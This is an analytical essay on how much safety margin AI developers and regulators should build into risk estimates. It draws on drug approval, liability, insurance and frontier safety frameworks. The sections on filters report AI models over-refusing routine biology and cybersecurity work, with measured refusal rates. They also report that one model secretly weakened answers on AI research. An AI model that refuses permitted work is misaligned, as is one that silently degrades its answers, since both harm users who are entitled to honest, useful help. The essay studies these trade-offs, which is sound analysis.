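Suppose each conversation with a new model is worth 10 cents more to users than it costs to provide, and each serious failure does $10,000 of harm. A million conversations then bring a benefit of $100,000. If the model fails *r* times per million conversations, the harm is $10,000 × *r*. The expected harm is therefore $10,000 times the mean of *r*, regardless of the rest of the distribution. The company should release the model if the expected harm is below $100,000.

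Suppose the developer's median is 2 failures per million conversations, again with a standard error of a factor of 2.7. Her mean is 3.3, so the expected harm is $33,000 and releasing the model has an expected net gain of $67,000 per million conversations. Her 95th percentile is 10.4, which implies $104,000 of harm, more than the $100,000 benefit. A board that used the 95th percentile would hold the model back and lose the expected gain.

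Expected harm calculated from the mean already accounts for how bad failures are, through the $10,000 assigned to each one. A board that thinks a failure is four times as bad can use $40,000, which raises the expected harm to $132,000 and rules out release. If it uses the 95th percentile as well, it counts the same concern twice. This is the arithmetic behind Nichols and Zeckhauser's view that caution belongs in the decision.

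Using the 95th percentile here has the same effect as multiplying the cost of a failure by 3.1. Nobody chose that weight, and it depends on how uncertain the developer is rather than on how bad the failures are. It would be 2.0 if the standard error were a factor of 1.6, 3.6 if it were a factor of 7.4, and only 0.24 if it were a factor of 55. In that last case, the board would be treating a $10,000 failure as if it cost $2,400.

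An upper bound can still be right for a yes-or-no decision if the harm begins only above a known level. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues apply what amounts to Page's rule to the weather. If precautions against rain cost a tenth of the loss they prevent, they are worth taking when the chance of rain is at least 10%, which is the same as when the 90th percentile of the rainfall forecast is above zero. A company whose staff can handle 10 failures per million, but would be overwhelmed by more, could likewise compare a chosen percentile of its estimated failure rate with that limit. The choice of percentile already accounts for how much worse it is to miss a danger than to overstate one, so the company shouldn't also lower the limit.

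### Harm that falls on everyone at once

The release rule needs a number for how bad each outcome is, and for a disaster that number may grow faster than the damage. Suppose a new technology would make a society 1% richer, unless it caused a disaster that destroyed 90% of the society's wealth. Someone who only counts dollars would accept up to a 1.1% chance of disaster. Someone who thinks every halving of wealth is equally bad would accept only up to 0.43%. If the disaster destroyed everything, the second person's formula would allow no risk at all and would no longer help her choose.

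Mondaq's *Why is risk aversion unaccounted for in environmental policy evaluations* makes a related criticism of the US government's guidance on cost-benefit analysis. It argues that ignoring risk aversion can be reasonable when only a regulation's own costs and benefits are uncertain, since a large population shares them, but not when the regulation reduces an existing chance of catastrophe.

The problem is harder when nobody can defend a probability. Sunstein (2014) traces this difficulty to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Regulators often respond with a breakeven calculation, which uses the same kind of reasoning as the choice between chemicals A and B. If a release would bring $500 million of benefit and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the release is worthwhile as long as it adds less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster.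 If experts' estimates fall on both sides of that figure, the board may do better to look for a safer option or more evidence.

### When it pays to wait

The release rule compares releasing now with never releasing, but a company can usually also wait. Suppose a board thinks a model has a 90% chance of being sound and bringing $100 million of benefit over the next year, and a 10% chance of having a hidden flaw that would do a net $600 million of irreversible harm. Waiting three months would lose a quarter of the benefit.

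| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Never release | $0 |
| Release now | $30 million |
| Wait three months for a test that always finds the flaw | $67.5 million |
| Wait three months for a test that finds it half the time | $37.5 million |
| Give the model to 1% of users for three months, then to everyone if no flaw appears | $67 million |

The expected benefit of releasing now exceeds the expected harm, but waiting for a test is better still, even if the test misses half of all flaws. Waiting stops being worthwhile only if the test finds fewer than three in eight. Much of the value of waiting comes from the release being irreversible. If the company could withdraw a flawed model after $50 million of harm, releasing now would be worth $85 million, which is more than waiting for a perfect test would be worth.

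In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that uncertainty about a new drug can be a reason to approve it. They agree that regulators should wait if a day or a month would resolve the uncertainty. But more testing is often very expensive, and letting people use the drug may be the only realistic way to discover rare side effects.

In one of their examples, a patient needs treatment in two successive periods. The old treatment works half the time. The new one could have any success rate from 0 to 100%, all equally likely, so its chance of working the first time is also one half. If it works, its chance of working again rises to two-thirds, and she stays with it. If it fails, she switches back. She can expect about 1.08 healthy periods, compared with 1 if she never tries the new treatment. If doctors had already seen the new treatment work in 100 of 200 cases, one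 more success would raise its estimated rate only to 50.2%, and trying it would gain her almost nothing.

The same reasoning applies to side effects. Viscusi and Zeckhauser imagine a drug whose risk averages 1% but could turn out to be 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1%. If regulators withdraw it whenever the risk proves to be 5% or more, it has a 90% chance of staying on the market, and its average risk in that case is about 0.28%. Patients are better off with this drug than with one known to have a 1% risk.

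Correcting an underestimated risk after release works only if someone notices the harm and acts on it. Of 548 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1975 and 1999, 16 were later withdrawn and 45 later received the agency's strongest warning. But Viscusi and Zeckhauser acknowledge that agencies dislike admitting mistakes, and that the diabetes drug Avandia stayed on sale in the United States despite considerable evidence that it caused heart attacks. An AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published.

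Staged release is meant to limit the harm while the developer learns from use. In the table it does nearly as well as a perfect test, assuming that three months of use by 1% of customers would reveal the flaw and that those customers would suffer only 1% of the harm. If one attacker among the early users could do all the damage, staged release would be worth only about $8 million, less than releasing the model to everyone at once, because it would delay the benefit without reducing the harm. The early stage can also miss a flaw that is rare enough.

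### Setting the error rate for new drugs

The most detailed attempt to calculate how cautious a regulator should be concerns drug approval. A new drug usually has to pass a statistical test that a useless drug would pass only 2.5% of the time. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that rate should be to minimize expected harm to patients with each of 25 deadly diseases. Their answer was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

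The method comes from a working paper of the same title by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015). Half the patients in a trial get the drug and half get a placebo or the existing treatment. Before the trial, the drug is equally likely to have a small benefit or to do nothing except cause side effects. Approving a useless drug harms each patient by 0.07 on a scale where 1 is death, a figure based on American data about harm from medical treatment. Rejecting a good drug harms each patient by an amount equal to the severity of the disease. To measure severity, Montazerhodjat and Lo add deaths to years lived with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition is, and divide by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. They also count the harm to trial patients who take a useless drug, and the harm to everyone else from waiting while a longer trial runs. They then compute the trial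 size and pass mark that minimize the expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best error rate | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

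The usual 2.5% significance threshold for approving drugs was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, because how bad it is to reject a good drug, compared with approving a useless one, varies by disease. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug is about ten times as bad, so regulators should approve any drug with at least a 9% chance of working. For prostate cancer, the chance has to be at least 58%.

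The exact figures depend on debatable assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo count the full severity of the disease as the harm of wrongly rejecting a drug, as if the drug would have been a cure, although their trials are designed to detect a small benefit. If a good drug removed only a tenth of the harm from pancreatic cancer, the best error rate in a trial of the same size would fall from 28% to about 8%. It would also fall to about 8% if only one drug in ten worked, rather than the assumed one in two. With both changes, it would be 1.4%, which is stricter than the current standard.

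A looser standard could also change which drugs companies submit. If a trial costs $25 million and approval is worth $1 billion, a company can profit from testing a drug it knows is useless if the drug has more than a 2.5% chance of passing. The case for varying the standard with the severity of the disease is therefore much stronger than the case for setting it at 28%.

The FDA has since issued nonbinding guidance on using Bayesian methods to judge whether drugs are safe and effective. According to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first way the guidance proposes to set the standard for success is to match a conventional false-positive rate. A trial designed that way can use Bayesian statistics without weighing the harm of rejecting a good drug.

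### Fear of causing harm

Viscusi and Zeckhauser think the FDA worries too much about *errors of commission*, such as approving a drug that kills people, and too little about *errors of omission*, such as rejecting a drug that would have saved people. They would weigh deaths from both errors equally, but they show how a regulator could openly give more weight to the first kind. If she counts a death caused by a drug as 1.5 times as bad as a death it could have prevented, she should accept a drug with a 10% chance of killing a patient only if it has at least a 15% chance of saving him. Setting separate limits on risk and benefit doesn't apply a consistent exchange rate between the two kinds of death, and can exclude drugs that would reduce deaths overall.

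Viscusi asked 91 American state judges to imagine running a drug company that had to choose between two drugs used in medical scans. The old one killed 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but some scientists put it at zero and others at 1 in 50,000. Although the new drug would be expected to kill a third fewer people, 57% of the judges chose the old one, mostly because they thought a known risk would lead to fewer lawsuits. The survey shows how someone can prefer the more dangerous product when the company faces the lawsuits and patients face the extra risk of death. It doesn't show that the judges misunderstood the risk, since the old drug could be a sensible choice for a company that expects to be sued.

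Officials gave a similar reason. When Viscusi and Zeckhauser ran a training programme at the FDA in the early 1980s, the participants resisted using subjective probabilities, mainly because they didn't want to be responsible for another drug like thalidomide, which was taken for morning sickness and caused severe birth defects in Europe. A regulator with this fear may choose a high estimate to protect herself, and readers can't tell from a 95% bound whether she did.

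### Minor failures and catastrophic ones

Once there is enough data on a frequent, minor AI failure, it hardly matters whether the estimate is a mean or an upper bound. Suppose that about once in 1,000 conversations, a model gives a wrong answer that costs $20 to fix. A pilot of 100,000 conversations would produce about 100 cases, and the 95% upper bound would be only about 18% above the measured rate. The harm is proportional to the number of failures, and the company can undo most of it. The company can therefore use the mean to decide on release, expand in stages, and use the quantile rule to decide how many support staff to hire.

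The choice matters far more for a rare catastrophe, but the quantile rule is little help there. If too little protection is 9,999 times as bad as too much, the rule calls for the 99.99th percentile. On a lognormal curve, that is about 5,000 times the median if the standard error is a factor of 10, and about 70,000 times if it is a factor of 20. A developer can't tell which standard error is right from tests in which nothing went wrong. She has better reasons to be cautious in the decision itself, by giving the disaster extra weight, waiting while useful evidence is on its way, and avoiding steps she can't reverse.

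One way to do this is to set a limit on the risk in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed the limits that regulators use in other industries. Many regulators set the acceptable risk of death for an individual at 1 in a million per year, but limits for accidents that kill many people at once differ enormously.

| Limit on accidents that kill 1,000 people | Unacceptable above (per year) | Acceptable below (per year) |
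|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The Dutch nuclear industry makes its limit 100 times stricter for each tenfold increase in deaths. The probability of an accident that kills 10 people can be at most 1 in 100,000 per year, and the probability of one that kills 1,000 can be at most 1 in a billion. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case, 1 in ten million per year for at least 1,000 deaths, falls between the British and Swiss figures.

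Koessler and colleagues suggest what form a limit on AI risk could take, such as a maximum increase in the probability that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage, but they don't propose a number. The limit would have to specify which harms count, over what period, and compared with what baseline. Limits that cover fewer harms should be stricter, because the risks add up. American regulators, for example, used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards from rocket launches, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million. Setting the level also means weighing benefits. Maritime regulators used airline revenues to estimate how much benefit society expects for each death it tolerates, but revenue would leave out much of what AI might contribute to science.

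Because AI risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would use limits on acceptable risk mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards, not as the sole basis for a release decision. They want regulators rather than companies to set the limits, with a larger margin of safety for harm that is more serious or harder to reverse. If a limit already includes that margin, the developer should compare it with its mean estimate of the risk. If the estimate's standard error is a factor of ten, using the 95% upper bound instead would make the limit about three times stricter than the regulator intended.

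## Who pays for caution, and who pays when it is missing

The calculations so far have treated the losses from missing a danger and from overstating one as if they fell on the same person, but they usually fall on different people. A developer who overstates a risk loses sales, and her customers go without a useful product. If she understates it, much of the harm may fall on people who have never used her model.

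### What a delay costs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

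The pause costs Anthropic time and takes staff away from model building. The company is moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which suggests shareholders didn't mind. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated over the weekend. Amodei argues that responsible practices also help the company recruit, which pushes competitors to copy them. If he is right, the recruitment benefit offsets some of the company's losses.

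The public gains less time from the delay than the company loses, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the later start to pretraining in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. The group estimates that keeping this up as progress accelerated would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

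The two or three days leave out the benefit Amodei gave as his reason. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day as before. The delay may also have cost the company very little. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether that is the case.

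The people most harmed by a delay may never know that it harmed them. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND simulated how many people would die on American roads if self-driving cars were allowed once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and how many would die if the cars were held back until they were 75% or 90% safer. The earlier start saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands. The people who died during the wait would have died in ordinary crashes, which nobody would have blamed on the regulator. However, a 10% margin is small, and if the developers had overestimated their cars' safety by more than that, the early cars would have been more dangerous than human drivers.

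### Whom the filters turn away

A developer can also release a model but block the topics that worry her, which shifts the burden from all her customers to those who work on these topics. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, using filters that sent flagged requests to an older, less capable model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company says it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it made the filters more precise.

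Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average combines most customers, who noticed nothing, with biologists, who could hardly use the new model for their work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports two outside measurements. One tester found that the older model took over on about 8% of a broad set of tasks, mostly science questions. Another reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

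In August Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the older model by about 85%. People with questions about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Anthropic still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design, so the filter continued to hinder drug developers. With the next version, described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, programmers could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Neither percentage measures what share of the remaining flags are mistakes.

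Narrower filters can have much lower error rates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a set of Anthropic's filters on 5,000 real conversations and found that they caused 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%, an expense the developer must absorb or pass on to every customer.

Even a filter that wrongly blocks only 0.38% of harmless conversations can refuse many of them for each attacker it stops. Suppose 1 conversation in 10 million comes from someone trying to build a weapon, and the filter catches every one. It also blocks about 38,000 harmless conversations per attacker. If each refusal costs a user $2 in wasted time, users pay $76,000 per attacker. The filter is worth that cost if at least 1 attacker in 1,000 would otherwise have caused $1 billion of damage, because the expected harm prevented is then at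 least $1 million per attacker. But biologists bear most of the cost and get no more protection than anyone else.

Users can see a refusal and try another model. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also had restrictions aimed at AI research that deliberately weakened answers without telling users. Anthropic estimated that these would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher who relies on a weakened answer may lose far more time than one who is refused, and she can't complain about it because she doesn't know it was weakened.

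A developer who publishes her model's weights can't rely on filters, because users can remove them. She could instead leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. But that would withhold the knowledge from people who defend computer networks as well as from attackers, and she couldn't restore it for the defenders by switching off a filter.

### Refusals that buy little safety

Filters are easier to justify to the people they inconvenience if they also stop attackers. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues tested for both the inconvenience and the protection. They gave 16 combinations of model and software 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research, and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which people do when developing antivenom. One hazardous task was to help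 produce an unnamed protein that only the attached file showed to be a toxin.

The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that they were reacting to alarming words. Most refusals came from filters that acted before the model examined the task. For example, such a filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused only 4%.

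These results probably make the filters look worse than they are. The hazardous tasks were written to avoid words that would set off a filter, so the test doesn't measure how well filters stop someone who asks openly. The researchers work for biotechnology companies, which would benefit from fewer refusals. They acknowledge that a developer might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks.

A second test suggests that models that refuse more often aren't necessarily more careful. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same prompts about protein design and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 best distinguished risky prompts from harmless ones but ranked only seventh in refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse than earlier versions at making that distinction, by the researchers' measure, and no better at detecting the riskiest prompts.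 *BioTIER* (2026), which covers 52 models, likewise concludes that developers can make models refuse more of the most dangerous biology questions without refusing more of the ordinary ones.

In cybersecurity, a false alarm can reduce safety. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 requests for help from people defending computer systems in an authorised competition. The models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. When a defender can't get help with a real attack, the people whose data she protects are also put at risk. A developer who counts only the attacks her filter prevents will therefore overstate its benefit.

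### The people who had no say

If a developer underestimates how often her model gives wrong answers, her customers suffer first. They can demand refunds or switch to another company, so she has a commercial reason to estimate that risk properly. She has much less reason to worry about harm to outsiders. If her model helps someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, most of the victims have no contract with her. They did not choose the risk or share in the profits, and they may never learn which model the attacker used. People living near the ethylene oxide plants are in a similar position, since they breathe the gas while hospitals and their patients get the sterile equipment.

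Excessive caution can also hurt people who never use an AI model, since they may still take a medicine that a biologist discovered with one. They are therefore better served by an accurate comparison of the harm from too much caution and the harm from too little than by the largest possible safety margin. But they can't bargain with the developer over either harm.

Some of the harm from underestimating a model's risk may fall on competing developers. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead to restrictions on every developer, including those that had tested more carefully. A company that considers only its own losses will ignore this harm to its competitors.

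### Two people who choose the wrong margin

Suppose a company is deciding how long to test a model with $200 million of expected harm. Each week of testing removes a fifth of the remaining harm but costs the company $2 million in profit and its users $3 million in lost benefits. The company expects to pay for a tenth of any harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation.

The first week of testing prevents $40 million of harm and saves the company $4 million of that. The fourth prevents about $20.5 million and saves the company just over $2 million. The fifth would save it only $1.6 million, so the company releases the model after four weeks. Someone who counted everyone's costs would keep testing as long as each week prevented more than $5 million of harm, for a total of ten weeks. An official who gets all the blame for harm but only a tenth of the blame for delay would test for 20 weeks.

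| Who decides | Weeks of testing | Remaining harm | Cost of delay | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4 | $82 million | $20 million | $102 million |
| Someone who counts all costs equally | 10 | $21 million | $50 million | $71 million |
| Official blamed mainly for harm | 20 | $2 million | $100 million | $102 million |

With these numbers, the company and the official do equally badly. The company gives too little weight to harm, but it also ignores the users' loss from delay, which partly offsets the error. It stops too early because it bears two-fifths of the loss from delay and only a tenth of the harm. If it bore a tenth of each, it would choose the right length, ten weeks.

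The company acts just as a fair-minded board would if it believed the harm was a quarter of its true size, while the official acts as if it were ten times its true size. In principle, a regulator could correct the company's decision by making it use a risk estimate four times too high. This is a real argument for conservative estimates, and it differs from Finkel's because it depends on who bears the losses rather than on what scientists don't know. But the regulator would have to know the right multiple, and an official who then used the same inflated estimate would test for even longer than 20 weeks.

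Competition makes the company's error worse. Part of its $2 million weekly loss may be sales that go to a rival, which is a loss to the company but not to society. If every company had to wait equally long, none would lose customers to the others by waiting. Amodei cites this competition as one reason he wants legislation. Karpf, a critic of Amodei, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

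Officials aren't always too cautious either. The FDA staff who feared another thalidomide expected blame for harm, but an official whose government wants to win a technological race may expect more blame for delay. *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that fears of harm from AI were overblown and told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic". He may be right about the risk, but an official with that view might well choose fewer than ten weeks for the testing period in the example.

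### Making the developer pay for harm

Liability law makes a company pay for more of the harm it causes. Sacks prefers liability to government approval of models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The European Union's new strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

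If the company in the example had to pay for all the harm, it would test for 14 weeks and the total cost would fall from $102 million to $79 million. Fourteen weeks is slightly too long, because the company would pay for all the harm but get only part of the benefit from an earlier release. If it were liable for two-fifths of the harm, it would test for exactly ten weeks. Courts don't aim for that share, but the average payment may still be lower than the full harm because some victims can't prove their case or never sue.

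Liability is a much weaker incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the $200 million of expected harm is a 1 in 5,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the company is worth $50 billion. It can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $10 million. The first week of testing would reduce that expected loss by $2 million, which is what the week costs, and any further testing would lose the company money. Making the law stricter wouldn't change this. Victims of a disaster may also be unable to prove which model the attacker used, and compensation can't bring back the dead.

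Compulsory insurance would make a company pay before anything went wrong and provide money for victims even if the company went bankrupt. Insurers also have a reason to want estimates close to the mean, because they lose money on claims if they underestimate the risk, and a competitor can offer a lower price if they overestimate it. For common failures, such as bad advice from a customer-service model, insurers could soon have enough claims to set prices this way.

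Insurers have no claims data on rare AI disasters, and a single disaster could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. An insurer would probably add a large margin, exclude the worst cases or refuse to sell a policy. Its margin might also come on top of the developer's. If the developer gave the insurer a 95% upper bound three times the mean and the insurer doubled it, the developer would pay six times the expected loss. American nuclear power has had compulsory insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, but the act also caps the industry's liability. Above the cap, the government decides who pays, so victims or taxpayers can still bear part of the cost of an underestimate.

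### Paying for better evidence

Better evidence can reduce the cost of caution without adding to the risk. Regulators could therefore require a wide safety margin by default and make whoever wants a smaller one pay for the research. Suppose a wide margin delays a model's release, which costs its developer $10 million a month, and a $3 million study has a 50% chance of justifying a smaller margin. The study is worth paying for if success would bring the release forward by more than 18 days.

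Anthropic's work on its biology filter followed roughly this pattern. The company started with a very broad filter, annoyed its customers, and paid for the research that let it narrow the filter. It checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and dangerous uses). But Anthropic both wanted a smaller margin and judged whether the evidence justified one. A regulator who adopted this approach would have to watch for the bias Finkel described, since companies have little reason to pay for studies that might show the risk is higher.

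The rule also works badly for people with little money. A small developer that loses only $100,000 a month would need to gain five years from the same $3 million study. A university biologist whose requests are blocked can't pay for a new filter, even if her research would benefit thousands of patients.

A publicly funded laboratory could test small companies' models for free, publish methods that everyone can use, and look for dangers that no developer has a commercial reason to find. The objection is that taxpayers would pay for evidence that makes a private company's product easier to sell. Charging AI companies in proportion to their revenue would move most of that cost back to the industry, and would burden small firms less than a fixed fee.

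Vetted access reduces the burden on another group, professionals whose work filters tend to flag as dangerous. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters, to approved cyber defenders and life scientists. An approved virologist can get help that the company would refuse to an anonymous user. This is better than loosening the filter for everyone as long as approved users are much less likely than other users to cause harm. But one approved user who is dishonest, or whose account is stolen, could do a great deal of damage.

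It also excludes some people. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it was available only to a set of American organisations, though the company said it was working with the US government to include more partners in the US and abroad. Until access widens, a vaccine researcher in another country faces the filter's full restrictions, and so might a capable student with no institution to vouch for her.

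### Whether strict rules protect the leaders

Sacks called Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. He meant that a leading company was using safety rules to protect its position. The charge has some economic logic. If a safety case costs $5 million, that is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 25% for one with $20 million. A leader can also profit from a rule that costs it money. If compliance costs the leader $100 million a year but drives out a competitor whose customers are worth $300 million a year to it, the leader gains $200 million a year.

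Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats a model as frontier if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Sacks warned that this would eventually cover much smaller companies. He has a point, because computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a limit that costs $100 million to reach today would cost about $3 million to reach in ten years.

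He also wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". Lawmakers could address much of his objection by raising the limit over time. But better training methods also let developers build more capable models with the same computing power, so a limit that rises as fast as computing gets cheaper could eventually exempt dangerous models. A limit based on tested capabilities would avoid this problem, though small companies would then have to pay for the tests.

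A company's motives don't determine whether its proposal is good. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for it to slow down. He concludes that people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, which supports outside regulation rather than fewer rules. The AI Futures Project likewise wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases. It expects disputes over these decisions, given the state of risk assessment, but considers this better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own products.

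Sacks's preferred alternative, product liability, is easier on small companies because they pay little until something goes wrong. This is a weakness when the harm is catastrophic. A model from a company worth $50 million could help an attacker kill as many people as a model from a company worth $500 billion, but the smaller company could pay only a ten-thousandth as much in compensation. Exempting it from testing would save its owners money by putting the people its model might harm at greater risk. Funding its tests through an industry-wide charge would protect those people and still let the company compete.

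## Norms for caution in AI safety cases

Companies that release the most advanced AI models in Europe are already expected to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a model is safe enough, but no rule sets its size. The expectation comes from the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts wrote the chapter, and its chairs expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the code is voluntary, because a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

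### A margin without a size

Under Measure 4.1 of the code, a company defines measurable tiers for each serious risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above any that its model has reached. The company explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, then applies them with a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for changes in the risk, weaknesses in the assessment and safeguards that fail.

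| Source of doubt | Examples in the code | A case from practice or research |
|---|---|---|
| The risk itself | The model's capabilities improve after the assessment | Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case adds a buffer for a year of better prompting |
| The assessment | Weak elicitation, or the poor record of similar assessments | OpenAI's forecast totals for nine kinds of harmful content were 22–37% too low |
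| The safeguards | People get around them, or they are switched off | Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off for 11 months in a system used by contractors |

A company could add 20% to its risk estimate or multiply it by 100 and call either margin appropriate. The record of past assessments is the easiest item to quantify. Over three releases, OpenAI forecast a combined 531 harmful replies per 100,000 and observed 732, so it would have had to multiply its totals by about 1.4 to be right on average. That multiplier would only correct a known bias, and the company would need a further margin for the chance that the next forecast is worse than usual.

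Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision. The report must describe the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which makes it close to a safety case. But if the company rates a risk only as "moderate", as the code allows, a reviewer can't check whether the margin is large enough.

### How three companies allow for doubt

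Google DeepMind's margin mostly allows for capability gains between assessments. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines critical capability levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For each level, the company sets a lower alert threshold, meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next assessment. It calls the gap between the two a safety buffer but does not specify its size.

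A company could calculate how large its safety buffer needs to be. Suppose models' scores on a dangerous-capability test rise by 5 points a month and the company assesses them every three months. The alert threshold then has to be at least 15 points below the critical level, or 24 points if progress speeds up to 8 points a month. Google DeepMind plans to test more often or move the threshold if progress makes the buffer too small. It may also move the threshold if a model sets off the alert but turns out to be far from the critical level. That change could be a sensible correction or could simply suit the company, and outsiders would need to see the old and new thresholds to tell which.

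The company also wants its tests to be conservative, because other people may work harder than its own testers to bring out a model's abilities. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" for each dangerous capability that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard itself if competitors don't. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The new policy adds a requirement to publish risk reports every three to six months explaining why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic acknowledges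 that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. In practice, the company also acts when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

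### When a company cannot rule a danger out

OpenAI had to make such a decision about Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out, based on preliminary tests, that Astra was Critical. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and paused any work with the model that didn't meet the stricter security rules.

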